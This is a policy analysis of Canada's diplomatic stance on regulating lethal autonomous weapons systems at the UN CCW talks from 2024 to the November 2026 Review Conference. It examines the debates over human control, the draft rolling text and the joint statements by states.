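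Work on bias was Canada's clearest initiative of the period. On 6 March it hosted a side event on the subject with the five other original sponsors and the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), which announced it as *Fixing Gender Glitches in Military AI* (2024). The topic needed a sponsor. States had argued in 2021 over whether to mention gender and racial bias, according to The Global Observatory's *AI is Often Biased* (2021), and UNIDIR's *Gender and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) notes that the GGE's final documents in 2022 and 2023 left out gender bias. But work on bias is not a substitute for a ban, because even an unbiased weapon could leave no room for human involvement, and Canada says it opposes such weapons.

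### Does existing law leave a gap?

Canada gave its fullest explanation for not seeking a treaty in the views it sent to the Secretary-General in 2024. It recognised "various options to address potential prohibitions", including a legally binding instrument, but wrote that it was "unclear at this stage what gaps" in existing law a new instrument would fill, and therefore what a treaty would contain.

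The rest of the argument depends on Canada's view, also stated in the Commentary, that armed forces cannot lawfully use a weapon that excludes human involvement. Canada understands "involvement" to include both human judgment and human control. On this view, states should seek consensus on how much involvement the law requires. They could then distinguish fully autonomous weapons, which are unlawful, from weapons that combine autonomy with enough human involvement to be lawful.

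In the meantime Canada would support "broad ranging consensus principles". One of them would require weapons with autonomous functions to "maintain an appropriate level of human involvement", which the articles Canada had sponsored a year earlier did not require. Canada also wanted such weapons to be trustworthy enough to keep unpredictability "sufficiently low", and suggested that states share good practices and information about their legal reviews.

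There is a sensible case for this order of work, because governments that cannot agree on what they are regulating may produce a treaty so vague that each can read it as it likes, or one that outlaws weapons already in lawful use. The United States has raised the second worry. In *Red Flags of Automating Violence*, a campaigner's account of the March 2024 session, Acheson (2024) reports that the American delegation said armed forces already use, "without legal controversy", some of the weapons others want to prohibit.

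But Canada's proposed next step undermines its doubt that the law has a gap. If states still have to agree on how much human involvement the law requires, then the law does not yet give them a clear answer. SIPRI (2021) identifies this as a central dispute in the talks, and SIPRI (2023) describes parts of the application of IHL to these weapons as "unclear or disputed". Canada could reply that the gap is in governments' understanding of the law, not in the law itself, and that they can close it by agreeing on an interpretation. That may be correct as legal theory, but in practice each state reviews its own weapons, often in secret, and without an agreed standard two careful reviewers could reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon.

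States' interpretations differed widely at the 2024 sessions. Canada wants to define a level of human interaction below which a weapon would be unlawful in itself. Israel argued that this was impossible. In August the chair proposed requiring the effects of LAWS to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". The United States, Canada's partner in the draft articles, objected that existing IHL does not require this, according to another campaigner's report, *The Minority Wins Again at the CCW* (Varella 2024).

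Some of the missing rules may lie outside IHL. A group of 16 states told the August session that IHL does not provide all the answers and asked the GGE to consider human rights law and ethics as well. IHL applies only in armed conflict, but police and border forces could use similar machines at other times. Canada took a broad view on a related point and was among the delegations opposing the word "lethal" in the definition, although the draft articles it had sponsored cover only systems that engage targets "with lethal force".

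The ICRC (2025) agrees with Canada that IHL already governs autonomous weapons even though it does not name them, but the ICRC (2026) still wants binding prohibitions and restrictions urgently. One reason is that states are loosening their own limits on where, and against what, they use such weapons. On that view, leaving the standard to national practice allows states to weaken it.

Project Ploughshares' *Submission on autonomous weapons systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* offers one way to fill the gap. The Canadian institute wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons aimed at people and autonomy in nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, and sorts other systems by risk. High-risk systems, which are those that could affect civilians' health and safety, would need "demonstrable human control in time and space". Moderate-risk systems would have to be transparent in how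 they work, and voluntary good practices could be enough for low-risk ones. A weapon that failed the control requirement for its category would be prohibited.

This scheme would give a government more guidance than Canada's principles do. A ban on targeting people would also remove the weapons in which biased profiles are most dangerous. The scheme still leaves much for negotiators to settle. The circling munition targets radars, but it could kill civilians beside one and would probably count as high-risk. Ploughshares does not give the limits needed to judge whether ten square kilometres and thirty minutes amount to control "in time and space". States would negotiate those limits as part of the treaty, whereas Canada wanted consensus on human involvement as the next step, before it was clear what a treaty should contain. Because any member of the forum can block agreement, Canada's approach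 allows a state opposed to new rules to stop the work before negotiations begin.

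## Canada and the decision on whether to negotiate, 2025 to November 2026

In 2024 Canada told the UN Secretary-General that it was unclear what a treaty on autonomous weapons would contain. The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) was already working on this question, because in November 2023 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) had told it to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument without prejudging its nature" in time for their Review Conference in November 2026. Diplomats could draft possible rules, but they had no authority to decide whether the rules would be binding or to negotiate a treaty. The chair, Ambassador Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, described the task as "nothing less, but also nothing more". Both quotations come from the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript of the day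 the group's last session opened, 31 August 2026. The UN makes these transcripts with speech-recognition software and does not treat them as official records, so quotations from them may not be exact.

### The rolling text

In den Bosch gave the group a first draft at its second session of 2024 and kept revising this "rolling text", as delegates called it, until September 2026. For most of that time he divided it into five boxes. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another machine-made transcript, records his later summary of the final version as covering the characterisation of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), the application of international humanitarian law (IHL) with related prohibitions, control and human judgment, measures to reduce risk, and responsibility.

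The draft had two tiers. It would prohibit weapons that nobody could use lawfully, including those whose effects the user cannot sufficiently anticipate and limit. It would regulate the rest, for example by limiting their targets, requiring tests and legal reviews, and making sure someone could deactivate them in time.

The draft also bore on a question Canada's own papers had left open, whether a munition that circles over ten square kilometres and strikes any matching radar counts as autonomous. Under paragraph 25 of the June 2026 version, a LAWS can identify, select and engage a target without intervention by the person operating it. A weapon falls outside the definition if the people planning or carrying out the attack determine the "specific target or group of targets". The chair proposed one clarification, repeating "specific" before "group". The munition's commander chooses a type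 of radar rather than a particular one, so the munition seems to count as a LAWS.

But Pakistan's delegate pointed out that commanders usually define a group of targets by its characteristics. If "every radar of this type in this area" counted as a specific group, the munition would fall outside the definition, along with most of the weapons that had prompted the talks. Pakistan asked the group to record that such a group did not count as specific. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wanted to change the phrase to "group of specific targets". Canada's delegate supported the chair's wording and added that grouped targets require special measures to make sure they are legitimate. He did not address Pakistan's point in that speech.

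In March 2026 the United States refused to accept the words "human control" and suggested "good faith human judgement and care" instead, as Varella (2026) reported for the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*. Many delegations thought this too weak. A commander can judge in good faith that a launch is lawful and then have no way to stop the weapon when a bus pulls up beside the target. "Control" suggests that the commander can still intervene, or has at least set limits tight enough to make intervention unnecessary.

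By late August some delegations had moved to "control and human judgment", a word order in which only the judgment has to be human. The British delegate defended this order, arguing that people exercise judgment while states put measures of control over their systems. Turkey welcomed the chair's recognition that control could be indirect and wanted to restore a sentence saying that it need not be constant. The final report uses the word order the British delegate defended. This should suit Canada, whose own standard of "appropriate human involvement" covers both judgment and control, but it also lets a government argue that limits in the software are enough control.

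### Which statements Canada joined

In May 2025 the General Assembly held two days of informal consultations on autonomous weapons in New York, where Australia read a statement on behalf of 21 states, including Canada. According to the Australian Mission to the United Nations' *Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), the 21 praised the GGE's progress and warned that a process outside it "would take us backwards rather than forwards". Canada also spoke for itself. Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) lists its delegate once, in the discussion of the chair's briefing on the GGE, and not in the sessions on law, humanitarian concerns, security, technology or ethics.

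Four months later Brazil spoke in Geneva for 42 states, comprising 39 CCW members and three observers. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) called the rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and said the group was ready to start them within the CCW. The 42 included nine of Canada's partners from May (Bulgaria, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, Portugal and Sweden) but not Canada. These nine evidently saw no conflict between the two statements, since both would keep the work in the CCW.

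Joining Brazil did not mean endorsing a treaty either. The 42 states asked for negotiations on "an instrument" without saying it had to be binding. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), a count by the monitoring team of the campaign Stop Killer Robots, notes that some of the states ready to negotiate on the text had never explicitly supported a legal instrument. Canada's doubts about a treaty therefore did not by themselves rule out joining.

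The list grew from 46 states at the end of 2025 to 76 by 4 September 2026, according to Automated Decision Research. Of the 76, 70 were CCW members, more than half of the convention's 128 parties. Much of the increase came in March 2026, when the African members of the CCW joined as a group. Canada is almost certainly not among the 76. Brazil updated its statement on 31 August, and in the transcript it names 41 states, not including Canada. Automated Decision Research puts the final number behind that statement at 47, so the transcript is missing a few names. But Canada spoke later the same morning and did not associate itself with Brazil.

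### Is Canada following its allies?

Observers have often attributed Canada's caution to its alliances. The Ploughshares Monitor wrote in 2022 that the positions of key allies probably accounted for at least part of Canada's ambiguity. Brazil's lists can be used to test this explanation.

The explanation fails if the allies are NATO as a whole. Sixteen of the alliance's 32 members were on the September 2025 list, and Greece and Hungary brought the number to 18 in August 2026. Canada could have supported negotiations alongside France, Germany, Italy and Norway. New Zealand, a fellow member of the Five Eyes intelligence partnership, also joined both times.

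The evidence supports a narrower claim much better. Ten states, including Canada, had sponsored the non-binding draft articles by 2024. Brazil named none of them in either year, but its 2025 list included all eight of the other known sponsors of Canada's paper on bias. Canada had worked with both groups, and on negotiations it stayed with the one that included the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia.

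This pattern does not show that the United States put pressure on anyone. The ten had written a text together on the premise that existing law already covers these weapons, and they may simply agree with one another. Military cooperation is another possible reason. Branka Marijan of Project Ploughshares told the Commons defence committee, in testimony on openparliament.ca, that Canada needed to explain more precisely how working with allies' potentially autonomous weapons would affect its commitments on human oversight. If American forces adopted a weapon that a treaty prohibited, Canadian forces fighting beside them would face awkward questions. They faced similar questions when Canada joined the Mine Ban Treaty and the United States did not, but the two countries' forces kept operating together.

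### Canada's own words

In its statements from this period, Canada spoke favourably of the talks but did not say what outcome it wanted. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 23 October 2025, Canada (2025) said it was "encouraged by progress" in the GGE, thanked the Dutch chair and repeated that all weapons must comply with IHL. It also complained of "procedural blockages" in the CCW, the forum it insisted on for autonomous weapons.

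Canada prepared a longer statement for the annual CCW meeting that November but never delivered it. Reaching Critical Will reports that the meeting lasted 31 minutes because delegations had agreed on a shortened format and skipped the general debate. Canada submitted its text as a paper instead, with a note of regret. Canada's *Working paper* (2025) credits the GGE with "incremental progress" and says that new technology requires renewed attention to "ensuring meaningful human control where it is required" to uphold the rules on distinction, proportionality and precaution.

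Canada had long preferred "appropriate human involvement", so its use of the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control", might be a step towards them. The words "where it is required" make any step small, because they imply that some uses of force do not require such control, whereas a campaigner would say that all of them do. Canada does not specify which uses it would exempt.

In the paper, Canada is bolder about incendiary weapons than about autonomous ones. It calls this "an opportune moment" to re-examine Protocol III, the CCW's rules on incendiary weapons, and suggests that states consider whether those rules are still adequate. So Canada was willing to question an existing CCW treaty two months after 42 states had asked to negotiate on autonomous weapons, though it does not mention their request in the paper.

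Canada took an active part in the March 2026 session. Automated Decision Research counted between five and nine Canadian interventions, which puts Canada around tenth among the 49 countries that spoke. SIPRI (2026) also advertised a joint briefing with Canada's Department of National Defence on how governments can buy military AI responsibly.

On the last afternoon in March, the chair asked how the group should prepare its final report. The transcript, another part of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), shows several delegations trying to protect the text. Austria, Brazil and Pakistan leaned towards putting it in an annex to keep it intact. Belgium warned that the forum "risks to become a debating club" and said that military commanders needed a clear framework because they would be held accountable when something went wrong. Canada thanked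 the chair, asked for advance notice of the topics for evening sessions, and echoed Australia's request for updates on the draft. These requests were reasonable for a delegation that has to consult its capital, but they did not indicate what Canada wanted the report to achieve.

Canada said much the same on 31 August. It called the CCW "the appropriate forum", promised to cooperate "in a spirit of consensus" and hoped for "a positive document" by the end of the week. Apart from supporting paragraph 25, it took no position on what should follow.

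### Should Canada have backed the text?

In a 2026 policy brief for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, law professor Craig Martin urges Canada to take a side. He mainly argues that the rolling text is "closely aligned" with Canada's stated views on human control and IHL. He adds that many regard this as the CCW's last chance to agree on significant limits, and that armed forces have arguably already used weapons with very little human supervision in Gaza, Libya, Ukraine and Iran. He also thinks Canada's work on bias and its history with humanitarian treaties would let it lead.

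Martin is right about the content. In 2024 Canada asked for an appropriate level of human involvement, low unpredictability, shared practice on legal reviews and attention to bias, and the June 2026 draft dealt with each of these. Canada had also complained that nobody knew what a treaty would contain, but the draft made this clear enough to start negotiating. Canada could still object to making such rules binding, but SIPRI (2025) had recommended that states wanting any kind of instrument build on the rolling text, whatever they thought of its legal status. A treaty on these lines would leave many autonomous weapons in use. The ICRC, which wants a treaty, says its aim is to prevent "the most unacceptable ones" and adds that clear rules would spare developers costly redesigns.

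Canada has not published a detailed case for holding back since 2024, but other governments have. In September 2026, Singapore's delegate accepted that many see a binding instrument as the "gold standard", but said that a premature one would hardly be effective if the states most capable of developing and operating these weapons stayed out. South Korea and Japan, two of Canada's partners in the draft articles, also stressed keeping the major powers in the process. Ukraine, which is fighting a war in which such weapons matter, told the GGE that an instrument's effectiveness would depend on states' readiness to accept it.

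This is a good argument against taking the subject to another forum, but a poor one against negotiating in the CCW, which was all that Brazil's group had proposed. The consensus rule would still have applied, so Russia or the United States could have blocked any treaty they disliked at the end. Canada would have risked wasting some years on negotiation, but not ending up with a treaty that the major powers had no say in.

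A better reason for restraint is that pressing for a treaty can make it harder to agree on the content. Turkey's delegate accepted the elements only as a "technical, non-binding reference" and objected wherever "should" had become "must". A government that thinks it is reading a draft treaty will contest the wording closely. Canada may have hoped that by not saying whether it supported negotiations, it could reassure such governments and help the two sides agree. But a state could declare its position and still do that work. Belgium, France, Germany and Singapore wrote the paper setting out options for the next stage, and the first three had been on Brazil's list for a year.

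### The report of September and the Review Conference

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, so Canada accepted it or at least did not object. The group recommended that the Review Conference consider and endorse the set of elements, without prejudice to later discussions, and decide by consensus how the group's work would continue.

A week later, Austria told the conference's preparatory committee that a few delegations had forced "partly fundamental changes" to the text at the last minute. Brazil said the final text no longer mentioned reliability, predictability or traceability, and no longer recognised the existing prohibition on weapons whose effects the user cannot anticipate or limit. Mexico would have liked firmer provisions on preventing bias. Canada had also been concerned about predictability and bias. A country that puts consensus first has to accept losses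 of this kind. It is difficult to tell from the public record whether Canada resisted the cuts.

Governments then disagreed about what the report was for. Austria, Brazil, Mexico, New Zealand, South Africa and Switzerland wanted to go straight to negotiations, and Brazil ruled out only extending the old mandate. France preferred negotiations too but was ready to compromise. The United States wanted several more years of work, with more meeting time and specialist subgroups, and expected these to be necessary whatever the mandate was called. Russia saw no convincing case for any new restrictions.

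The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November. Canada was not among the seven states that proposed opening negotiations there. By the conference's mid-point, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Russian objections to the rules of procedure forced some formal meetings to be cancelled, and the negotiators finished after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November, according to Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026).

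The parties agreed to spend two more years working on a possible accord, and left open whether it would be binding. The United States, Russia and Israel had opposed binding rules. The conference president, Julien Thöni of Switzerland, called the deal a significant achievement. A diplomat from a country that wanted new law told Reuters it was "disappointing but could have been much worse". AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) was fairly hopeful, while Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, stressed that the parties had failed to agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Both descriptions are fair, because the parties have two more years and can draw on elements that the GGE adopted by consensus, but any state can still refuse to turn those elements into law.

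No record has turned up of what Canada said at the conference or which outcome it supported. The agreement is close to what Canada's earlier statements suggested it would support. The work stays in the CCW, the major powers are still taking part and the legal form is undecided. Reuters reports that some observers and former military officials now want states to consider a process outside the CCW, as Canada once did for landmines. Canada called such a move a step backwards in May 2025, and it was still defending the CCW as the place for the talks in its speech of 31 August 2026.
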